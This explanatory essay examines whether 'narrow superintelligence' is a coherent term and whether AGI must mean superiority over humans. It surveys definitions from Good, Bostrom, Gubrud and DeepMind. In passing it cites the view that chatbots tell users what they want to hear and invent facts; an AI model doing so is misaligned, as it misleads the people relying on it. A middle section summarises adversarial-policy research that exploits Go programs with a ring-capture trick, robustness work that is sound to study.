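# Is "narrow superintelligence" a coherent term, and must AGI be defined by superiority over humans?

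## Two disputes about words, and the terms they use

"Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are names for artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed humans at intellectual work. Writers on AI disagree about what a system must be able to do to qualify as either.

One dispute is whether a chess engine can be called a "narrow superintelligence". The strongest chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else. Some writers use the phrase for such programs. Others hold that a superintelligence must be far better than people at nearly everything, which would make the phrase a contradiction. The example goes back at least to 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the simplified account given in the University of Notre Dame's *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, Deep Blue considered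 a range of possible moves and, for each one, a range of replies its opponent could make. That procedure is of no use outside the game. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

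The other dispute is about what counts as AGI. Suppose a system could attempt nearly every mental task that people do, from writing a letter to learning a new game, and did each about as well as an average adult. Someone who emphasizes the word "general" will call it AGI because it has the range of a human mind. Someone who expects AGI to do the work of specialists will not, because a system that performs like an average adult would be bad at most professions, such as medicine or bridge design.

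OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to when it released its model Astra on September 3, 2026. By some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago, as the science journalist George Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, but by others, current systems still lack essential faculties.

### Breadth and performance

Breadth and performance are separate scales. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks and domains in which a system is competent. A domain is a field of activity, such as chess or medicine, that contains many tasks. Performance is how well a system does a given task. It is usually stated relative to a reference group, such as median adults, skilled adults, the best individual or an organised team of experts. A system is human-level at a task if it does about as well as the stated group, and superhuman if it does better.

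Musser treats the level of intelligence as a dimension independent of generality. Musser's two examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word in a text), which were general but barely articulate. The table below places five systems on both scales, including AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

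| System | Breadth | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Faster and more accurate than any person |
| Chess engine | One game | Better than the best human players |
| AlphaFold | Prediction of molecular structure | Far beyond what a person can do unaided |
| Current general-purpose model, such as Astra | Very wide: most work that consists of text, code or images | Uneven: superhuman at some tasks, below human level at others |
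| Imagined all-round system | Everything people do with their minds | Better than every person at every task |

The calculator, the chess engine and AlphaFold are about equally narrow, and all perform at a superhuman level. Hardly anyone would call a calculator a superintelligence, though, so anyone who calls the chess engine one needs a reason to exclude the calculator. That reason can't be breadth, because the two barely differ in it, or performance, because the calculator also beats people.

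The scales of performance and breadth each have a complication. Performance is measured task by task. This makes no difference for a calculator, but a general-purpose model can perform at a different level on every task, so any single figure for it is some kind of average. Breadth depends on how well a system must do a task to count as competent, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about how broad a system is. An early chatbot could say something relevant about law, medicine and cookery, which makes it competent in all three if the standard is low, but in very little if the standard is that of a licensed practitioner.

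Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this kind of worry much further. They argue that there are too many possible goals and environments for anyone to list and weigh them without being arbitrary, so any overall score for general intelligence will have an equally plausible rival that gives a very different result. This is a serious objection to a single score but a weaker one to rough comparisons of breadth. They themselves grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If one system can do everything another can and much more, it is broader however one weighs the tasks. But when two systems' abilities only partly overlap, the answer can depend on the weighting.

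### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word's present use. In a 2019 lecture, Yorick Wilks traced it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and to I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Turing's. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires both maximum breadth ("all the intellectual activities") and performance well above that of the cleverest individual ("far surpass"). A chess engine does not meet it, because it far surpasses people in only one activity.

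Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since it would surpass people at every intellectual activity and designing machines is one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people only at designing intelligent machines would support the same conclusion, unless that activity itself requires wide knowledge. Good's view of the design problem gives some reason to think it does, since he held that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

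The standard definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has published two versions of it. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom's reasons were partly that they are not intellects and partly that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A chess engine also fails this breadth requirement, by a much wider margin.

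In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This requires almost the same breadth as before, slightly less than Good's "all", but the comparison is vaguer because "humans" has replaced "the best human brains". In a passage from the book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom says that many machines and animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains. For example, bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. He is more concerned about machines with enough general intelligence to replace people across the board, although he has also allowed for a "domain-specific superintelligence".

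"Artificial general intelligence" comes from a different discussion. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud was writing about arms races and worried about what would happen once machines could run factories and armies without human labour. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition did not require such systems to resemble the brain or be conscious.

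Two details of Gubrud's wording matter to the later dispute. "Rival or surpass" means that matching is enough, and the comparison is with the brain's complexity and speed rather than with the quality of anyone's work. The nearest thing to a standard for the work itself is that the system can take a person's place. However, Gubrud did not think machines would remain merely equal to people. A machine that reasoned as people do would not tire or lose concentration, it would have direct access to calculating hardware and databases, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through a twenty-year education. He concluded that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability.

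Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought back the term AGI and made it popular. Goertzel and a small group of others used it to promote a return to building thinking machines, after a period in which, he told Musser, people took anyone who talked of such things for "a nutcase". The group fully expected machines to overtake people, but did not make that part of the term's meaning. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and has described AGI as an abstract notion with no intrinsic connection to particular human characteristics. He says researchers talk so much about "human-level AGI" because it gives them a concrete target and makes evaluation easier.

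A 2025 Google DeepMind statement by Legg and three others uses later, less abstract wording. It describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", so the human level is part of the definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the statement as typical.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the contrasting term, "narrow AI". In 2005 he applied it to AI that performs a specific and useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". Kurzweil set no upper limit on performance, so a program can be the best chess player in the world and still be narrow AI, because "narrow" refers to its specific function. He expected programs to become less narrow as engineers combined methods and gave them wider domains.

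### One sequence, two scales

These terms form a familiar sequence in which narrow AI leads to AGI and AGI leads to superintelligence. The sequence assumes what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model of intelligence, in which one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, with humans as the benchmark somewhere along the line. Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar picture. A machine starts far below the human baseline, reaches approximate parity with it, later equals the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally attains a "strong superintelligence" that vastly exceeds it.

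The steps from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence differ in both breadth and performance. Narrow AI is defined by its limited breadth, whatever its performance, while superintelligence is defined by both. AGI sits between them. The word "general" implies wide breadth, and many definitions also require human-level performance.

So the move from narrow AI to AGI adds breadth and can reduce performance. Deep Blue played chess far better than the system in the earlier example that does everything about as well as an average adult, yet that system comes later in the sequence. The move from AGI to superintelligence mainly improves performance, since the breadth is largely there already. On a chart with breadth on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the sequence is not a straight line, because it first runs to the right, possibly sloping down, and then turns upwards.

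Both disputes are about places on that chart that the sequence does not describe well. "Narrow AI" correctly describes both a chess engine and a bad spam filter, but it doesn't indicate that the chess engine plays better than any living person. "Narrow superintelligence" adds that information. But for anyone who learned "superintelligence" from Good or Bostrom, the word already implies breadth as well as performance, so "narrow" removes half its meaning.

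The name "AGI" and the term's position halfway between the chess engine and the superintelligence suggest different definitions. The name mentions only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes by the name and says in Musser's article that "we got AGI when we started to have language". His reason is that the language models of 2023 could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The position also suggests a level of performance, and readers who go by it expect at least human ability. Google DeepMind has tried to settle the matter with levels that grade breadth and performance separately.

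Many people now go further and use "AGI" to mean something superhuman, a usage Agüera y Arcas complains about. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, is a clear example. It treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for the same thing, which it defines in words very close to Bostrom's. Under this usage, AGI is no longer a separate middle stage in the sequence.

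The slide is easy to understand, because if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than a person at many of them, a point made in the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book. In 1997, Gubrud made a related forecast that AI systems would probably evolve through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, says that present chatbots already surpass people in so many ways that their makers would have to "dumb them down" before they behaved like a normal human being on ordinary tasks. She says they also have deficits that normal adults do not have. If she is right, AI may reach great breadth and superhuman performance in most domains without ever resembling an ordinary person.

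## What "superhuman" means: better than whom, at what, by how much

"Superhuman" is a comparison, so nobody can check the claim without knowing which people the system outperforms, at what task, under which conditions, and by how much. A pocket calculator is superhuman however one fills in these details, but most other systems are superhuman only for some choices.

Whether a program counts as superhuman at the board game Go depends on which people it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* suggests that programs played better than human beginners by 1987, but dates superhuman play to 2017 and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. In the thirty years between, Go programs were better than some people and worse than others.

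### Which people

The median adult is the lowest bar in common use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The difficulty of reaching that level depends on the task. Most adults have never played Go, so a program that follows the rules and uses some simple tactics plays better than the median adult. Nearly all adults can find their way across a town, so the median adult does this almost as well as anyone.

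Other proposals for testing AGI compare AI with people who have more schooling. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world situations require knowledge that people usually gain through formal education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult". But even well-educated adults lack the skills of most professions, so a comparison with skilled adults has to use people who practise the skill, such as radiologists.

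The next standard is the best individual. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarizes Google DeepMind's scheme of levels, in which a "competent" system outperforms more than half of people and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. The best individual is a different person for each task. If a system equalled the best chess player at chess, the best doctor at diagnosis, and the best person in every other field, nobody could match it across all fields, even though it didn't surpass the best person in any of them. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that performed at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

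They reserve "ASI" for a system that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve by any means, including handing the task to its best member. A collective therefore can't do worse than its best member, but how much better it does depends on the task. Thousands of engineers can divide up the design of an airliner, but a chess move is hard to divide. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) imagines all the world's grandmasters agreeing on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its authors would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the grandmasters won one. They acknowledge that nobody has run the experiment. Most comparisons with collectives are also untested, because assembling the experts would cost too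 much.

Tools complicate all of these comparisons. A grandmaster with a chess engine can play at least as well as the engine by copying its moves, so no engine is better than people who can use it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks that people and systems do each task under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. This makes the test fair, but the result still depends on which tools the testers allow.

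### The moving target

Genewein and colleagues point out that any threshold set by human performance keeps moving, because people become more capable as their technology, education and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it, so no system could count as a superintelligence.

Professional Go shows a milder version of this. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. The engine is the likely cause, because in a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, Korean Army players without access to such an engine did not improve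 significantly, while their peers with access did.

The style of play changed too. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's breakthrough, and has stayed above its old level. This is weaker evidence of improvement than the studies of decision quality, because the rise began after 2008 and stronger human players generally have lower tension than novices. But together, the studies suggest that a program that only just beat the best player of 2015 might lose to today's best player.

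Genewein and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting the human comparison group to the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialized research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. It must also be faster, perhaps ten or more times faster. Genewein and colleagues judge that such a group could not get around the test by building a superintelligence first.

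Fixing the date keeps the standard from rising over time, but the standard is still higher in some fields than in others. The technology of 2010 includes chess engines, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov thirteen years earlier. At chess, the reference group is therefore grandmasters with computers, together with programmers who have ten years to improve the software. A system would have to beat the best engine this group could write for 2010 hardware, which is much harder than beating the grandmasters alone. Nobody can assemble the group, so we can only estimate its performance.

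The authors also considered a definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They rejected this partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. They also thought it invited a misunderstanding. Even if people could add nothing to the system's cognitive work, they would still have to direct that work towards results they find useful, so they would be far from obsolete. These are practical reasons to prefer the dated definition, but they do not make the alternative incoherent.

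### Chess: how large is the margin?

Chess allows an unusually exact statement of the margin. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score, per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Equal players each expect 0.5. A player 400 points behind expects about 0.09.

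ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026) ranks Magnus Carlsen first, with a rating of 2860 in blitz, the fast form of the game. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list of May 16. The 932-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.005 per game, or one point in roughly 215 games, which is equivalent to two draws and 213 losses.

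This figure is more precise than the evidence behind it. An Elo rating only compares players within one pool, and the two ratings come from separate pools, one of people and one of programs. Even a single program's rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. But even a large error would not change the conclusion. If CCRL's scale overrated the engines by 300 points, Carlsen would still expect only one point in about 39 games.

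The calculation also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must have the highest rating and should usually beat C. This prediction has failed in Go.

### Go: losing to a weak player

The margin in Go is even larger, at least by Elo rating. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the same formula, the best human player could expect to score about one point in 1,600 games against it. According to the study, "humans will just lose every match" against such programs.

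In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but could not see the network's internal values. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

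Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

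This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, the project's record of matches involving people, shows that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, so giving each player a single rating cannot account for all three results.

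People can use the trick too. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as a strong amateur. He studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a public Go server. In the other game he captured the ring but still lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose.

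KataGo's developer then added positions like these to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two new ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first new defence, they alternately trained the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's own type was causing the weakness. The table gives the win rates of the adversaries they trained or retrained against each program.

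| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same training continued, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same training continued, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

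The defences did make attacks harder. For example, against the program that had gone through nine rounds, one newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Any fixed attack was also fairly easy to defend against. But none of the programs withstood all the new attacks, most of which were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not, and no program they tested met this standard.

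A forum post about the first experiments is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American for its article *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

Wu's answer is the best of these because it states the conditions. KataGo's average is measured against opponents who play ordinary Go, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the losing positions rarely occur in human games, although a player who knows the method can reliably create them. So KataGo still plays better than any professional in ordinary games, but a person can beat it. Some definitions of "superhuman" don't allow such losses. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial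 General Intelligence* (2022) calls a general AI superhuman only if it outperforms the human player in at least one game, is outperformed in none, and never plays below the human average in the judgement of experts. If that standard were applied to Go alone, Pelrine's wins would disqualify KataGo.

These defeats do not show that people understand Go better than the programs do. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Pelrine had no computer at the board, but he had learned the method from one, so his wins are also an example of technology making people more capable. No human player has faced a test like this. The adversary practised on an opponent that could not learn from its losses, and nobody can make a champion play thousands of games without remembering any of them. A similar search might find blind spots in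 people too.

The experiments show that a program can play very well on average and still make an error that people easily avoid, since amateurs soon learn to recognize the ring. How common such errors are in other fields is less certain. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause may be that these programs train by playing against themselves.

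### AlphaFold: better than which alternative?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. This is true, but the comparison is an easy one to win. Scientists who needed a structure usually measured it in a laboratory, for example by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, instead of trying to predict it in their heads.

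Whether AlphaFold is superhuman compared with laboratory measurement depends on which ability we compare. Researchers judge its accuracy by checking its predictions against experimentally determined structures. On that test, it can at best match the experiments, so it cannot be superhuman in accuracy.

AlphaFold is far ahead of experimental methods in quantity. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it has predicted more than 200 million structures, in some ways achieving what would have taken experimental methods "millions of researcher-years". The estimate is plausible, since at one week of work per structure, that many would take nearly four million years, and many structures take much longer than a week. The words "in some ways" are needed because a prediction can be wrong where a measurement would not be, and a scientist who depends on the details may still want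 the experiment.

AlphaFold even compares well with the group that Genewein and colleagues use to define ASI. Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years would supply hundreds of thousands of researcher-years, well short of millions. If they spent that time in laboratories, AlphaFold's output would be larger than theirs. But they could also spend it writing their own prediction program, and nobody knows how good that program would be with the computers of 2010.

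## Who calls narrow systems superintelligent, and who objects

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supports both sides of the dispute over "narrow superintelligence". Bostrom uses "superintelligence" on its own only for general systems, so he excludes Deep Fritz, a chess program that is intelligent only at chess. But he also accepts the term "domain-specific" superintelligence, as long as the writer states the restriction.

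Bostrom did not use this allowance when he rated the game-playing programs of his day. In his table, he rates the programs for chess, Scrabble and the card game FreeCell "superhuman", along with IBM's Watson, which beat the two most successful human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He describes essentially all the systems then in use as "narrow". He also did not use the allowance for an imagined system that was talented at programming and AI research but below human level in most other respects. He thought such a system might improve itself until it became a superintelligence, but he called its initial abilities relatively modest.

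### Who uses the phrase

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, call Deep Blue and AlphaZero examples of "domain-specific or narrow superintelligence". They credit Bostrom with the idea of domain-specific superintelligence, which they take to mean AI that vastly surpasses people in specific cognitive domains but is useless outside them. They consider Deep Blue the narrower of the two, since AlphaZero plays Go and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as chess. They probably wrote the paper several years before it appeared online in 2025, since their examples of existing AI advisors are Siri, Alexa and automated financial planners.

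This usage barely satisfies Bostrom's condition, because "narrow" indicates that there is a restriction without specifying it. "Chess superintelligence" would be more informative.

Erler and Müller need the phrase because they write about using AI to improve human decisions. They consider a moral advisor that is better informed than any human expert and better at working out what a person's own values imply. It would be superhuman at moral reasoning without having to be an AGI. If engineers could build it, they could probably also build superintelligent advisors on money, health or careers, and people might consult several and weigh their advice. Erler and Müller are unsure whether a world with many such systems would be stable, since AGI might soon follow. They think that even without AGI, the advisors could threaten many occupations, including, to some extent, Erler and Müller's own.

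The moral advisor would probably not be narrow. A chess program only has to handle chess, but advising on whether to continue a dying patient's treatment requires an understanding of medicine, law and families. Erler and Müller's phrase therefore covers systems of very different breadth, from a program that plays one game to one that could comment on almost any human decision.

"Superintelligent" also describes restricted systems in the debate about *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler. *Ten years ago, everyone was talking about superintelligence, the singularity* (2019), a review of the report, contrasts general-purpose superintelligent agents, which act independently in the world, with "superintelligent services", which turn inputs into outputs in a specific domain. For example, a service for AI research would be good at solving certain research problems, but human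 researchers would still have to apply its results and build something new. The services are supposed to be safer partly because they are restricted, so "superintelligent" can only refer to their performance here.

In an online discussion of Drexler's report, one reader argued that AI had already far surpassed human intelligence because AlphaZero had reached superintelligent levels in three games. Someone replied that this was true only in some domains, and that computers had been better than people at arithmetic for decades. The first reader forgot the restriction to three games and drew a conclusion about intelligence as a whole. Calling AlphaZero "superhuman at three games" would have made that conclusion less tempting.

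In 2025, the phrase also spread to engineering research, where a Princeton group wrote of "domain-specific superintelligence", and to business, where Microsoft wrote of "medical superintelligence". These look like the same usage, but a company's choice of words is weaker evidence of what a term means, because the company has a commercial reason to choose the most impressive word available. Scholars' usage is stronger evidence because they can be criticized for departing from a definition they have given.

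"Medical superintelligence" names its domain, as Bostrom would want, but medicine includes diagnosis, surgery and breaking bad news to a family. A system that beat doctors only at diagnosing illnesses from written case reports would be superhuman at one medical task, so the phrase would greatly overstate its breadth. This problem hardly arises with chess, because playing chess is nearly the whole domain.

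### Who objects

The most direct objection is in a footnote to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), by John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel. The footnote mentions an "alternative terminology" that divides superintelligence into narrow and general kinds, so the phrase was evidently in use by August 2021. Sotos rejects the terminology because it is wordier and "corrupts the Bostrom/Good definition".

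The first complaint is fair, because anyone who accepts "narrow superintelligence" has to write "general superintelligence" for what Bostrom called simply "superintelligence". The second is right about Good, whose definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, but it goes too far in defending Bostrom, who allowed the restricted use himself.

Genewein and colleagues say that AlphaFold and AlphaGo are not ASIs because each is superhuman in only a single domain. Their employer, Google DeepMind, built both programs and would have gained some prestige from calling them ASIs. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* is more cautious. It notes that AI is often much more capable than people in a narrow domain such as chess, but that "superintelligence" is "usually used" for systems that are far ahead of people in most domains. This is a claim about common usage, so a few exceptions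 do not refute it.

However, some of the people who reserve the word for broad systems also add "general" to it. Genewein and colleagues expand ASI as "artificial general superintelligence", although no letter of the abbreviation stands for "general". Chilson and Schwitzgebel also write "general superintelligence". The addition may only be for emphasis, but it would be unnecessary if every reader took breadth for granted. Sotos wanted to avoid this extra word.

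The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* objects that Stockfish dominates chess without being perfect at it, a complaint unrelated to breadth. The discussion there mentions fortresses, defensive positions that the stronger side cannot break through and that engines can misjudge. It also mentions composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep. People can solve some of these because every move is forced, while a computer has too many possible continuations to search.

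On this view, a chess superintelligence is possible, but Stockfish does not play well enough to be one. This is a stricter standard of performance than Bostrom's, which requires only that a superintelligence greatly outperform people. Applied to chess alone, his standard would not disqualify a program that beats every grandmaster but misplays a few odd positions.

### Savants and hyperintelligence

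Critics of the phrase still need a name for systems like AlphaFold. The plainest is "superhuman narrow AI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues use in Google DeepMind's scheme of levels. It describes performance and breadth in separate words and keeps "superintelligence" for systems that are also general. But it does not indicate how far a system surpasses humans, since it covers both a program that barely beats the world champion and one that never loses to anyone.

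Sotos prefers the term "savant", which he defines as any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in only one or a few domains of interest". He charts two imaginary systems across 20 domains. The savant surpasses people in two domains and the superintelligence in all but three, so he evidently takes "virtually all domains" to allow some exceptions.

Sotos counts both a pocket calculator and a protein-folding program as savants, although he notes that they differ greatly in complexity. He says that "savant" and "narrow superintelligence" are two names for the same category, so anyone who uses the second name with his definition must call a calculator a narrow superintelligence. His term has the advantage that "savant software" sounds less absurd for a calculator. He uses the category to argue that people equipped with savant software are a more immediate danger than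 a superintelligence.

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses the same word for different systems, calling chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini "savant systems". She considers them general intelligences because they combine information from many subjects and can respond to new situations. She calls them savants because they have both extreme abilities and serious deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, and sometimes behave erratically. She distinguishes them from systems that excel only at chess or Go, which she says have a "calculator-like kind of intelligence".

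Sotos uses the calculator as one of his main examples of a savant, while Schneider uses it to show what a savant is not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel blur this difference when they explain Schneider's term. They describe a savant system as having some abilities below the normal human standard and at least one above it. Taken literally, this includes Deep Blue, which was above the standard at chess and below it at everything else. They clearly do not intend this, because they also say savant systems are more general than typical narrow AI.

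Schneider uses the broader term "hyperintelligent AI" for both savant systems and superintelligences. She introduces it because she thinks AI could go from savant to superintelligence without ever matching an ordinary person, so people waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning would not get one.

The term "hyperintelligence" makes some claims easier to establish than they sound. The first premise of Schneider's main argument is that there will eventually be hyperintelligent AI, and she concludes that this is already true because savant systems exist. Similarly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call hyperintelligence a much more likely outcome than general superintelligence. It must be at least as likely, since every superintelligence is hyperintelligent by definition. Their substantive claim is that even very capable AI will probably keep some weaknesses that people do not have.

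The table compares how each term applies to three kinds of system.

| Term | Chess engine | Current chatbot | All-round superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, without a qualifier (Bostrom) | No | No | Yes |
| Domain-specific or narrow superintelligence (Erler and Müller) | Yes | No | No |
| Superhuman narrow AI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Savant (Sotos) | Yes | Only if it greatly exceeds people in just a few domains | No |
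| Savant system (Schneider) | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperintelligent AI (Schneider) | No | Yes | Yes |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a different worry, that "savant" borrows a contested label for people. "Savant syndrome" means having a cognitive or developmental disability together with an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across several centuries. The term replaced the offensive "idiot savant", and the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, does not recognize the syndrome as a condition. Many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic because others have often stereotyped them as savants, though not all highly intelligent autistic people are savants and some savants are not autistic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who recommends treating such skills as part of the normal variation in human ability.

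This is a good reason to avoid the word when another will do. The comparison also fits Sotos's examples poorly, because a person with savant syndrome still sees, moves about and deals with other people, whereas a calculator only does arithmetic. Schneider's chatbots are a closer match because they have a wide range of abilities, a few of them extraordinary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own term is "strange intelligence", meaning intelligence that works or behaves unlike ours. This term avoids the offence, but it can't replace "savant" or "narrow superintelligence" because it doesn't indicate how broad a system is or how well it performs. For example, an image classifier that performs badly can be as strange as one that performs very well.

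### Is "superintelligence" becoming a weaker word?

Some people who write about the dangers of AI also complain that "superintelligence" no longer conveys how powerful a system they have in mind. In early 2026, one of them proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is far more capable than humanity as a whole, because people had started to apply "superintelligence" to systems that were very good at some programming tasks but unreliable at other work. Defending a simple word against loose use seemed hopeless to this writer, who preferred to give the dangerous kind a name too clumsy for anyone to want to use casually.

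Others thought it was too soon to give up. One objected that, until very recently, nobody seemed to use "superintelligence" for being better than most people at specific tasks, and asked whether Deep Blue or a calculator would count. The narrow use is older than that, as Bostrom's allowance and the "superintelligent services" of 2019 show. But in those cases the restriction was stated or obvious from the context, whereas newer uses tend to leave it out.

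The proposal also addressed AI with weaker performance. An AI slightly better than the best person at everything might still lose a contest with humanity as a whole. Some participants were happy to call this a moderate superintelligence. Others thought "super" should imply a different category of ability, as it does in "Superman", who is far stronger than the strongest man.

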